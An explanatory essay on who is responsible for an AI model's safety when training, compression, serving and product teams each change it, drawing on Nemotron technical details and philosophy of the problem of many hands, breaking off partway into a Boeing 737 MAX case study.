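# Who is responsible for a model's safety when training, compression and deployment teams all change it

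## How several teams shape one model's behaviour

Several teams usually share responsibility for one AI model's safety. One team trains the model and another shrinks it so that it costs less to run. Others write its standing instructions, filter its inputs and outputs, and connect it to tools such as a web browser or a company's records. Any of them can change how the finished product responds to a dangerous request or a vulnerable user. The product can therefore cause harm even if every team did its own job acceptably, a situation philosophers call the problem of many hands.

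A model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Software combines the weights with a user's text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and repeats this until the answer is complete. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights, and a handover is when one team passes a model, or a changed version of it, to another. The public uses a model as part of a larger system, so a safety test of the model alone does not test the whole system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing.

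The same survey counts six stages of development, from collecting data to monitoring after release, and notes that different developers sometimes carry them out. Arranged by who does the work, the path from training to product usually looks like this:

| Stage | What changes | Who usually does it | What they see | What they often cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | All the weights | The developer's training team | Training data, raw abilities | Which products will use the model |
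| Safety training | The weights again | The developer's post-training team | Example requests and wanted answers | Later compression, instructions and tools |
| Evaluation | No weights, but the decision to release | Internal testers, sometimes outsiders | Scores for the version in hand | Versions and settings nobody gave them |
| Compression | Precision or number of weights | An efficiency team or an outside firm | The model before and after | Why the safety data looks as it does |
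| Serving | Sampling settings, chips, software | An infrastructure team or hosting firm | Speed, cost, errors | What the application is for |
| Product | System prompt, filters, tools | A product team or application builder | Real users and their complaints | Training data, sometimes the exact checkpoint |

### Training the weights, then training them again

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) documents most of this path in unusual detail for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super, a model with 120 billion weights. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. NVIDIA started with the weights of an earlier model, Nemotron 3 Super, and continued training with distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). At each position in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts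 the student's weights until its probabilities resemble the teacher's. This went on for a trillion tokens. The teacher was the base version of a much larger model, the version before safety training, so the student could hardly learn the finished teacher's refusals from it.

Later stages can also undo earlier ones. After Super had learned to handle very long documents, NVIDIA trained it further on software engineering, using shorter texts. In a side-by-side trial, the extra training raised the score on a hard set of programming tasks from 6.4 to 10.4 per cent, but lowered the score on a test with a million tokens of input from 79.9 to 33.5. NVIDIA needed another short round of training to bring the second score back to 81.0. The damage came to light because somebody reran the older test. Similar damage to a model's refusals could go unnoticed if nobody reran the refusal tests.

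Safety training comes in the next phase, post-training. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model example conversations with good answers, and reinforcement learning lets it produce its own answers and rewards the better ones. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that the safety examples were mixed with examples of reasoning, chat, image reading and tool use. NVIDIA largely reused the safety data from its larger model and added material on weapons-related hazards and demographic bias. All of this training produces one set of weights. The tendency to refuse depends on the same weights as the ability to write code, so there is no separate safety part that a later team could agree to leave alone.

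NVIDIA then trained specialist copies of the model and distilled them back into a single one. Some test scores peaked within a few steps of distillation, then declined. To limit this drift, NVIDIA used a frozen copy of the starting model as the teacher for prompts that belonged to no specialist, which pulled the student back towards the starting model's behaviour. A safety team could ask for a similar safeguard for refusals, but only if it knows about the distillation in advance.

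An evaluation team runs fixed sets of requests through a model and scores the answers, without changing any weights. One common safety score is the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model declines. A score applies only to the checkpoint and settings that were tested, and most later work changes one or the other.

### Making the model smaller

Compression means making a model smaller or cheaper to run, by quantization, pruning or distillation. Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision, for example 4 bits instead of 16. Four bits allow only sixteen patterns. In NVFP4, the 4-bit format NVIDIA used for Super, these represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Every block of sixteen neighbouring weights shares one multiplier, called the scale.

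If the largest weight in a block is 0.30, the simplest rule maps it to 6, the largest available value, which makes the scale 0.30 ÷ 6 = 0.05. A weight of 0.17 in the same block becomes 0.17 ÷ 0.05 = 3.4, which rounds to 3, the nearest available value. When the model runs, the software reads it back as 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, about 12 per cent too low. A smaller weight of 0.02 becomes 0.4, rounds to 0.5 and is read back as 0.025. If the largest weight had been 0.60, the scale would have doubled and the 0.02 would have rounded to zero. The scale itself must also fit in limited space, so real results differ slightly from these. NVIDIA tried this rule but preferred one that searches for the scale with the smallest total error.

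NVIDIA's compressed Super takes up about 75 gigabytes, where 16-bit numbers would need nearly 250. Although the compression is called 4-bit, NVIDIA rounded only the layers that hold most of the weights to 4 bits. It kept the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, at 8 bits and left the image encoder at 16. Other teams choose different layers to round to 4 bits. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) compares three 4-bit versions of the same 27-billion-weight model. One has all 496 of its main weight layers at 4 bits, while the other two keep whole families of those layers at 8. A customer who hears that a host runs "the 4-bit version" therefore still doesn't know which layers were rounded to 4 bits.

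Precision can also be decided early. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describe how NVIDIA ran much of the pre-training of Super's predecessor and Super's teacher in the same 4-bit format, keeping some layers at higher precision. The training team had therefore already made some of the decisions that a compression team might consider its own.

Pruning removes the parts of a model judged to matter least. For Lightning, a smaller model in the same family as Super, NVIDIA took a drafting component from a larger model and cut the component's specialist sub-networks from 512 to 128. The component predicts several tokens ahead to save time, and the main model checks each prediction, so careless pruning of the component mostly slows the model down, whereas pruning the main model's weights would change its answers.

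In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA set two conditions for accepting a compressed model. It had to keep at least 99 per cent of the original's accuracy at the median across benchmarks, and its answers could be no more than 5 per cent longer. The model met both, keeping 99.62 per cent of the accuracy with answers 0.44 per cent longer. The published comparison covers programming, science, images, long documents, chat and languages. It lists no refusal test, though NVIDIA may well have run one elsewhere. A compressed model could therefore have met both conditions even if it no longer refused some of the requests that the original refused.

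NVIDIA also briefly retrained the rounded copy to match the 16-bit original, a method it calls quantization-aware distillation. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) reports that the method restores accuracy even without the full training data. An outside firm that has only the weights can therefore retrain a model, and publish good scores for it, without having the examples used to train the original to refuse.

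### Running the model and building a product on it

Serving a model means running it for users, and serving software does not always handle numbers the way training software does. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) describes a "train–serve gap" for an earlier model. The training software kept recalculating its rounding scales, but most serving software is built for fixed scales, so NVIDIA had to make converted checkpoints. The arithmetic can also depend on the chip. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the compressed Super uses 4 bits for most weights and for the intermediate results they multiply, while on other chips those intermediate results stay at 16 bits. A hosting firm can therefore change the model's arithmetic by moving customers to different machines, even if the checkpoint stays the same.

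Serving teams check their work against the measure they care about. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a document-reading model whose developers kept a change only if the new code produced exactly the same bits or the score on 749 documents stayed within the noise. That rule is sensible for a document reader. But if a chat service applied it using a single accuracy score, its model could stop refusing requests it used to refuse, and the team might never notice.

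The serving team, or the customer, also sets the temperature, which controls how often the software picks a less likely token. This can change how often a model refuses without any retraining. The software applies a temperature *T* by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling so that they add up to one. In a toy case with two possible continuations, a refusal at 90 per cent and compliance at 10, the probability of refusal drops to 75 per cent at *T* = 2 and rises to about 99 per cent at *T* = 0.5.

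The product team adds layers around the model. It writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's text, and adds filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. It may also add scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, use tools and act over many steps. These layers have large effects. NVIDIA ran one experimental version of Super under five different agent programs, and its score on the same programming tasks ranged from 58.0 to 67.8 per cent. Those scores measure skill, but there is little reason to expect the model's caution to vary less when these layers change.

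### One company or a chain of companies

These teams may all work in one company, or they may be split among a developer that trains the model, a hosting firm that compresses and runs it, and an application builder that sells the product. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that summarises doctors' visits. One organisation supplies the language model, the app's maker fine-tunes it, and two unrelated hospitals supply the data.

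Teams inside one company can look at each other's records, and somebody has authority over all of them. Separate companies deal with each other through contracts and keep trade secrets, and an application builder may learn from its own users that a model has changed. Hopkins and colleagues draw this kind of chain as a graph, with arrows from each component to whatever is built from it. Each builder in the graph typically knows its direct suppliers, perhaps their suppliers, and little beyond that. Builders also have less control over changes further up the chain, some of which they cannot reverse. Hopkins and colleagues largely assume that teams within a single firm can sort such problems out. That is true of access and authority, but they also note that a large organisation may contain fairly independent divisions, which can be as opaque to each other as two firms.

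The two settings overlap in practice. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traced relationships among about 9,700 organisations in more than 13,000 public documents. These organisations range from chip makers and cloud firms to application builders and investors, so the count doesn't show how many contribute to any one product. In the same study, a single firm often held several roles. OpenAI, for example, does research, supplies models and runs a chatbot. NVIDIA compressed Super itself, as in the one-company setting, but also released the base, post-trained and 4-bit checkpoints for anyone to build on. An outside builder who starts from the base checkpoint gets a model that has not had the safety training.

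### Why safety does not divide like a list of parts

Testing each team's safeguard separately does not show how safe the whole system is, because the safeguards can fail on the same requests. Suppose a model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests and a filter catches 90 per cent of harmful answers. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, 50 get past the model, and only 5 get past the filter if it also catches 90 per cent of the answers to those 50. But those requests may have got past the model through innocent wording, and the same wording may produce innocent-looking answers that the filter misses. If the filter catches only 40 per cent of them, 30 harmful answers reach users even though both teams have met their targets. When a compression team changes which requests get past the model, the filter's old score no longer applies, because it was measured on a different set of answers.

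Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call this kind of interaction a cascade. Components change what other components receive, so their effects can add up, cancel or turn into something nobody designed. Neumann and Singh group the changes into those that add information or tools, alter how the model processes a request, personalise, restrict, or reformat the answer. They add that each party can generally see and control only what it manages, and that typically nobody sees the whole cascade.

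Neumann and Singh give the example of a workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee writes about feeling overwhelmed. A company database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a server attaches a crisis plan. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, then writes a reply to match. A passing complaint has become a formal report, and it is hard to say which part of the system failed. The example is invented. It shows that such a failure is possible, but Neumann and Singh do not measure how often this happens. Hopkins and colleagues offer some firmer evidence from experiments on fairness. When an upstream model met a fairness standard, the trade-off between fairness and performance changed for models that others built on it, even when those builders used a different standard.

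Tests of the finished product are necessary and can reveal some harmful combinations of components. But Neumann and Singh point out that these tests often cannot show which component, or which pairing, produced the result, and the people who have to repair the product need to know that. Hopkins and colleagues compare the mixture to a blended soup, unlike Lego bricks, which can be separated unchanged. In their formal version, different histories of upstream choices can lead to the same final behaviour, so the behaviour alone cannot identify the history.

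The Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one matters less. For example, a filter may well catch what a compressed model lets through. But this benefit shrinks if the compression team skips a refusal test because there is a filter, while the filter team has tuned the filter to the model as it was before compression.

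Suppose a company puts a 4-bit copy of another firm's model behind its own filter. The developer has never seen that combination, the host knows the copy but not the users, and the application builder may not know that the weights have changed. Who must do what before the product is released, and who is responsible if it goes wrong?

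## What it means to hold someone responsible when many contributed

Being "responsible" for a product can mean having duties to carry out before release. It can also mean being to blame if the product goes wrong, and sometimes having to pay for the damage. Two teams that use the word differently can argue over who is responsible even when they agree on all the facts.

Suppose a training team teaches a model to refuse requests for dangerous instructions and tests it at 16 bits. A compression team rounds the weights to 4 bits and checks that the model still scores well on ordinary tasks, the only check required for acceptance. A deployment team adds a system prompt and a filter, and launches the product on the date management set. A user asks an innocently worded question about combining two medicines, gets a dangerous answer and is badly hurt. The 16-bit model would have refused to answer.

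### Four meanings of "responsible"

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four things that "the compression team is responsible for the dangerous answer" could mean, adapting a list by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Causal responsibility means that the rounding was one of the causes. Role-responsibility means that preventing such answers was among the team's tasks or duties. Legal liability means that a court could punish somebody or order them to pay. The fourth sense, moral responsibility, has two parts. An outcome is attributable to people if it was their doing, so that others can fairly ask why they acted as they did. Those people are also accountable if it would be fair to blame them or demand an apology.

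On this account, people are morally responsible for something only if they helped to cause it, but neither helping to cause it nor holding a particular role is enough to make them responsible. Porter and colleagues criticise a UNESCO recommendation under which responsibility and liability should "always" fall on people according to their role in an AI system's life cycle. Harm may follow even when everyone in those roles has worked properly.

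Role-responsibility is forward-looking because somebody assigns a duty in advance to ensure that something does or does not happen. Liability and blame are backward-looking because they concern what has already happened. Much of the difficulty with many contributors comes from backward-looking responsibility.

### From government offices to software

The phrase "problem of many hands" comes from the study of government. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or everybody together. Thompson thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person caused, and whether that person acted knowingly and freely.

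In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem in computing and counted it as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three were that people treat bugs as a natural hazard for which nobody answers, that they blame the computer itself, and that software companies own and profit from their products while disclaiming responsibility for them in their licence terms. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updates the four barriers for machine learning.

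Blaming bugs has become a more plausible excuse since 1996, because a statistical model is certain to make some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent. Its developers can call any single missed cancer an expected error. If accuracy drops in use, they can call that a bug too, even though the cause may be negligence or poor testing. A compression team could excuse a lower refusal rate in the same way, since rounding always loses some information. Somebody has to set a limit before seeing the compressed model's refusal rate, so that an acceptable loss can be distinguished from a careless one.

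Blaming the computer has also become easier. Singhal (2026) observes in *The Conscience Fallacy* that a trained model combines the work of many people in a single object. Its behaviour depends on those who wrote its data, ranked its answers and drafted its principles, but after a failure only the model is visible, and people usually say it "went rogue". Singhal wants the people and institutions behind it to answer instead, each according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. The opposite mistake is just as common, and it too puts the blame on whatever was nearest to the harm. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled.

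In their 2015 book *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, the engineering ethicists Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart defined the problem more strictly. According to the definition quoted in a *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of the book, the problem occurs when it is reasonable to hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but unreasonable to hold any individual in it responsible. This rules out a case that Thompson's wording allows, in which a guilty person exists but is hard to find. The group has a responsibility gap because someone ought to answer for the outcome, but it would be unfair to make any particular person do so.

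Better records help with the first situation. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through borrowed components as a solvable technical challenge. But even perfect records would not close a true gap, because they would only show that everyone had an excuse. Telling which situation a company is in requires examining those excuses.

### Five conditions for blame, and who escapes them

*Moral Responsibility in R&D Networks* (Doorn, 2011) collects the conditions that philosophers usually require for blame to be fair. They disagree about the exact wording, but the list is fairly stable. In the invented case, a different party can appeal to each condition.

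| Condition | What it requires | Who seems to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The party can understand and choose | The model itself |
| Causal contribution | An action or omission helped bring about the harm | Possibly everyone, if the harm would have happened anyway |
| Knowledge | The party knew, or should have known, what could follow | The training team, which never heard of the 4-bit version |
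| Freedom | The party had a real alternative | The deployment team, which could change neither the weights nor the date |
| Wrongdoing | The party broke some norm | The compression team, which met its acceptance rule |

The model is the least controversial party to excuse from responsibility. Porter and colleagues take the standard view that present AI systems are not moral agents, so a model can have tasks but no duties. The people on the three teams are plainly able to understand and choose.

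Causation is harder to judge when several things go wrong at once. Under the ordinary test, a team's fault caused the harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose a dangerous answer gets out whenever at least two of three faults are present: thin safety training, careless rounding and a badly tuned filter. If all three are present, the answer would still get out without any one of them, so by that test none of the teams caused the harm.

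Porter and colleagues use a test that avoids this result. A fault counts as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that would have been sufficient for the harm. Thin training and careless rounding are sufficient together but not alone, so both are causes. The filter also passes the test when paired with either of them. The test identifies which teams were causes but doesn't measure how much each contributed. Other researchers have proposed numerical measures of causal contribution, but these leave out what people intended or foresaw, as *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* notes of one of them.

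A similar excuse to the causal one is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, remarks that this is often true in organisations, where one employee can easily replace another. But if it excuses the first person, it also excuses the replacement, and so on until nobody is left to hold responsible. He concludes that it cannot be a good excuse for anyone.

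He also holds that ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Not foreseeing the exact mistake does not excuse managers who should have expected mistakes of that kind. The training team may not have known about this 4-bit copy, but developers routinely compress large models, as NVIDIA did with Super. A team that hands over a model without mentioning the need to repeat the refusal tests can hardly claim that it did not expect compression. It may still truthfully say that it could not have predicted which requests the compressed model would fail to refuse.

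Thompson suggests interpreting "I had no choice" as "I did not choose my options". He compares people who say this to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship, but still decides which to do. Similarly, the deployment team is responsible for how it used the options it had. It could not retrain the model or move the launch, but it might have been able to block medical questions for a month, or tell management in writing that nobody had tested the 4-bit copy for refusals.

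The compression team has the best excuse, because it did what its rule required. Whether that excuse holds depends on which norm applies. Doorn points out that criminal law must state its norms beforehand, while the norms of daily life can be much vaguer. If any professional engineer in this field would have repeated the refusal test, the team fell short of an unwritten standard. If there is no such custom, whoever wrote an acceptance rule that measured accuracy but not refusals may be at fault. If nobody had the job of thinking about refusals after compression, there is a gap in responsibility.

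Describing the outcome precisely also makes it easier to find who is responsible. Nobody can answer for "the user's injury" as a whole, but an identifiable person decided to hand over the 4-bit copy without a refusal test. Thompson makes the same point about an oil spill, where it is easier to find who skipped the usual precautions on the well than who caused the environmental damage.

Thompson thinks that even after the excuses have been examined and everyone has received a fair share of blame, the disaster often still looks larger than all of their faults combined. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that claims of an unavoidable shortfall in responsibility are hasty and result from the method used to reach them. The invented case gives them some support. Two of the three human excuses became much weaker under questioning, and the third held only because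 no one had assigned a duty, which a company can do before anything happens.

### Duties set in advance and blame assigned afterwards

People assign duties to prevent harm, and they assign blame after harm to get an explanation, an apology or a repair. According to the review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Van de Poel and his co-authors sort five meanings of responsibility this way: obligation and the virtue of taking responsibility are forward-looking, while accountability, blameworthiness and liability are backward-looking.

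Assigning duties and assigning blame also require different evidence. Someone assigning duties has many possible harms to consider, most of which will never happen, and needs to know who could prevent each one and whether they have the necessary access, time and authority. Someone assigning blame has a single event to explain and needs to know what each person did and knew at the time. Tests run after the accident show what was wrong with the model, but not that anyone could have known it earlier.

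A duty can prescribe an action or a result, a distinction that Robaey, Spruit and van de Poel (2017), in *The Food Warden*, take from the philosopher Robert Goodin. For example, a team could have a duty to run 500 harmful requests through every rounded checkpoint, or a duty to ensure that the rounded model refuses as reliably as the original. The first duty is easy to check, but the team can fulfil it and still miss a danger that the 500 requests do not cover. The second covers that danger but may demand more than the team can deliver.

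Porter and colleagues give four criteria for when it is fair to impose a duty: it should be clear, suited to the situation, feasible, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The compression team's duty to preserve refusals would not be feasible if the team had no harmful test requests to use. It would conflict with the team's other duties if the team's bonus depended on finishing before a date that left no time for testing.

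An unfulfilled duty connects the two kinds of responsibility. Blame requires wrongdoing, and wrongdoing, as Robaey and colleagues explain, can consist in failing to do one's duty. Suppose the company had required in writing that the compression team repeat the refusal test and not hand over a copy whose refusal rate had dropped by more than one percentage point. The team in the invented case would then have lost its best excuse, and the gap would have closed before anyone was hurt. But the duty does not make blame automatic, because a team that ran the test honestly and missed an unusual wording would have done what it was told to do.

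People do not always connect the two in this way. Robaey and colleagues brought together 11 participants from government, industry and research to discuss an imagined product, a bacterial sensor in meat packaging that would replace the expiry date. The group identified 11 things that could go wrong and voted on who should deal with each. They assigned five to the research and development phase, more than to any other, by a clear majority or unanimously. The participants then read a story in which children fell ill after eating hamburgers from a snack bar, and the owner found that some of the sensor pockets had been ripped open. Most blamed the retailer, which in the exercise meant the snack bar, even though nine of the 11 participants said the developers should have foreseen such a case.

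Some participants said the retailer was to blame until somebody proved a mistake further up the chain. Robaey and colleagues suspect that people look for distant causes when they assign duties and for near ones when they assign blame. This is a hypothesis at most, because the group was small, included no consumer representatives, and judged a single, deliberately vague story. But it fits the idea of the moral crumple zone, and it suggests that deployment teams, who are nearest the user, may well get the blame for duties that belonged to others unless there is a record of who had them.

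Doorn describes three perspectives on assigning responsibility in engineering, which lead to different answers about who should repeat the refusal test. The merit-based perspective is about fairness to the people who may be blamed, so the compression team should repeat the test only if it has the means to do so. The rights-based perspective focuses on whether the people exposed to the risk gave informed consent and who will put things right if they are harmed. Under the consequentialist perspective, the test should go to whoever would prevent the most harm, which is probably the compression team, since it has both versions of the model.

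Doorn finds the consequentialist perspective best suited to engineering work, but sees that it can conflict with fairness, because the most effective person to make responsible may not deserve the risk of blame. She doesn't think a single criterion can settle the matter, so she proposes a procedure, based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, in which the people involved discuss their different ideas of responsibility and look for a division they can all accept. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* reviewer responds to a later version of this idea by objecting that there may be no such division, because people who disagree about what fairness means have little reason to agree about what is fair. A manager can break the deadlock within one company, but there may be nobody who can do so between companies. In the invented case, much of the conflict between effectiveness and fairness disappears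 if the training team shares its test requests, since the most effective tester then also has the means to do the job.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young put more emphasis on forward-looking responsibility. Her social connection model, set out in 2006, was mainly about injustices such as sweatshop labour, where millions of shoppers and firms contribute without breaking any rule. Young held that everyone who contributes to such a process shares a responsibility to change it, and that they can meet this responsibility only by acting together. She did not single out culprits. How much each should do depends on their power, their privilege, their interest in change and their ability to organise with others.

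Young's model of responsibility suits a supply chain better than three teams in one company. Application builders who always choose the cheapest host help to create a market in which nobody pays for refusal tests, and no builder can change that alone. Within a company, the model would give all three teams a share in fixing the problem but would not set tasks or deadlines for any of them. Young meant it to supplement ordinary blame, and a company would also need to assign specific duties.

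### Whom to blame inside an organisation

After a harm, someone has to decide where in the organisation to place the blame. The Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens compared four ways of doing this in *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998).

Under the corporate model, the organisation is responsible as if it were a person. This is convenient for outsiders, who don't need to know which team did what, and the organisation can usually afford to pay. But Thompson notes that if only the organisation is to blame, its members are either all equally guilty or all excused, whatever they did. The model is also less useful when the contributors are separate firms, because each can blame another.

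Under the hierarchical model, the person at the top answers for everything below. This simple rule gives leaders a reason to ask questions, but a chief executive may not know how a compression team rounds weights. According to Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, political leaders who "take responsibility" typically suffer few consequences, and the search for others who are responsible often ends there. This approach also requires a hierarchy, which may not exist. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* raises this difficulty for self-driving cars, which often come from loose networks of developers without a clear chain of command.

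The collective model holds every member responsible for the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes the standard worry that this is unjust to members who did not directly cause the harm. It also may not motivate anyone. *Research funders' roles and perceived responsibilities* uses a similar fourfold division in healthcare, where one danger is that no one will take on a task that everyone is responsible for.

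The individual model judges each person by what they did. Bovens thought it the most promising of the four, and it fits the conditions for blame best. But it requires detailed knowledge of what happened inside the organization, and the blame can fall on junior staff because their actions are easy to find in the records. If companies expect engineers to answer as individuals, they need to give them a protected way to object or refuse. If there is a remainder of the kind Thompson describes, this model cannot account for it.

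That remainder is one reason for treating an organisation as an agent in its own right. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the idea in *Group Agency* (2011). Their argument starts with the way groups combine opinions, and it is easy to rebuild with the three teams. Suppose a company releases a model if a majority of its three team leads answer yes to each of three questions:

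| | Is the safety training adequate? | Does the 4-bit copy still refuse? | Does the filter catch the rest? | Would this lead release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training lead | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Compression lead | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deployment lead | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Each question passes by two votes to one, so the company releases the model even though all three leads think it should not. List and Pettit would say that the decision is the company's own. They hold that a group can be fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can form a judgement about it and can control what it does. Pettit had argued in 2007 that in such cases the group may be responsible while none of its members is.

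Still, each of the three leads knew they had an objection and could have asked for a direct vote on release. Somebody also chose a procedure that didn't include one. Porter and colleagues accept that institutions can be morally responsible, but only in the sense that their agency reduces to that of their members. Thompson doubts that the philosophical answer changes much in practice, since a court can fine an organisation and the public can condemn it whether or not it is a moral agent. But he rejects blaming only the organisation. For a company that releases models, the argument may be useful for showing that a group can approve every part of a release even when all its members doubt the whole.

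### Responsibility for the design of the organisation

In his later work *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson argues that many disasters originate in the structure of an organisation, and that people with the knowledge and power to change a defective structure are responsible if they leave it alone. On this view, the responsible people in the invented case would include whoever wrote an acceptance rule without a refusal test, and whoever later noticed the omission and could have corrected it.

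Trying to identify who designed a faulty structure raises the problem of many hands again, because structures result from many decisions over many years. The people who knew of a defect may not have been the people with the power to fix it. Thompson therefore focuses on assigning responsibility for the future. After a failure, investigators should separate the structural defects from the individual errors. The organisation should then name particular people as overseers, who monitor its structure and change it or recommend changes. If the same defect causes harm again, everyone will know whose job it was to deal with it. Thompson admits the irony that this solution involves even more people.

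The overseers have to be independent, so that nobody can pressure them, and knowledgeable, so that they cannot plead ignorance. These requirements conflict because much of what overseers need to know comes from colleagues and friends inside the organisation, and those friendships make them less independent. An overseer who spent years as an engineer on the compression team knows where the rounding goes wrong, but may be reluctant to delay a former colleague's release.

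Thompson uses the commission on the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example of how not to investigate, because it deliberately avoided blaming individuals. The commission wrote that "information was not shared" and "analysis was not pooled", without saying who failed to do either. Thompson thinks this left reformers unable to tell which jobs to redesign. He does not insist on punishment, only on finding out who decided what and which alternatives they had. He believes a less tactful report would have produced better reforms, though there is no second commission to compare. Similar passive wording in an incident report ("refusals were not re-tested") would leave a company just as unsure about what to change.

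### Three objections

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to Young that forward-looking responsibility lets people off, because those who did badly have nothing to fear if we only ever ask them to do better next time. She argued that once the time for acting has passed, someone who ignored a duty is guilty of having ignored it, and it makes no sense to keep looking only forward. Her objection seems right. We can still set duties in advance, but each needs a deadline, which can be a date or an event. For the refusal test, the obvious deadline is the handover.

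The opposite worry is that blame makes people hide things or keeps them from helping. Doorn describes the collapse of a television tower in Texas in 1982. Riggers, a small firm, had to lift the last section of an antenna, but the microwave baskets attached to it got in the way of the cables. Antenna Engineering, which had designed the antenna, refused to let Riggers remove the baskets because it had allowed this on an earlier job and been held liable when the baskets were not put back properly. Riggers improvised an extension for the lifting point and asked Antenna Engineering to review it, but the company declined, again for fear of liability. The bolts on the extension failed and five people died. Riggers had underestimated the stress in the bolts by a factor of seven, an error that a competent reviewer could well have caught.

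Fear of liability kept expert knowledge from the people who needed it, and a training team might refuse to comment on a compressed model for the same reason. But the firm could refuse because nobody had agreed to be responsible for reviewing the new plan. If the contract had required the firm to review every change to the lifting plan, refusing would have carried more legal risk than reviewing. So the case is at least as strong an argument against vague duties as against blame.

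It also helps to separate explanation from blame. Porter and colleagues note that NHS England's guidance advises investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it with blame. They reply that nobody can learn from an accident without discussing its causes, and that asking people for their reasons is not the same as blaming them. Cooper and colleagues use another idea from Bovens, that accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a regulator or an oversight committee. The actor must explain itself and answer questions, and may face sanctions. A company could demand a full explanation after every incident but reserve sanctions for people who conceal a problem or knowingly skip a duty. Engineers would then have less reason to stay silent, provided they trusted the company to keep to this policy.

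The last objection is that some responsibility gaps are acceptable, or even welcome. The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some decisions involve a conflict between values with no good resolution, and that taking responsibility for them has its own drawbacks. Handing some of these decisions to machines may therefore be a relief, even if it leaves nobody to blame. Other philosophers doubt that there are many real gaps. Porter and colleagues report one view that gaps arise only when a system behaves in ways nobody could foresee, and that even then responsibility traces back to the people who chose to risk deploying it.

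Danaher's argument has little force in the invented case, because deciding whether to run a refusal test on a 4-bit model is not a tragic choice. The test is a small burden compared with the harm, and running it sacrifices no value. His conclusion is more persuasive where all three teams tested carefully and the model still failed on a request no one could have anticipated. Blaming someone then would be unfair and would only teach the teams to avoid difficult products.

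The injured user still needs someone to turn to. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* uses Danaher's term "responsibilisation" for voluntarily accepting a responsibility that would otherwise belong to nobody, and applies it to doctors who rely on AI systems whose workings they cannot inspect. A company could do something similar by promising before release to investigate any serious harm and help the person affected, whichever team's work was involved. The company can keep this promise even if no team is to blame.

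## What engineering accidents show about changes made between teams

The compression team in the last section is invented, but investigators have described real accidents in which one group changed a product while others kept relying on a check made before the change. Few failures at AI companies have been investigated in as much detail. The most fully documented case is the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Boeing 737 MAX

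Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Boeing had put larger engines on an existing design and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. To compensate, Boeing added a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS acted without a command from the pilots and relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air.

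The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. Test pilots then found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed, so in March 2016 Boeing let MCAS work at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigator, the stabiliser could travel only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction. If the pilots did not correct them, two activations at the new limit could use all of that travel, compared with seven at the old limit.

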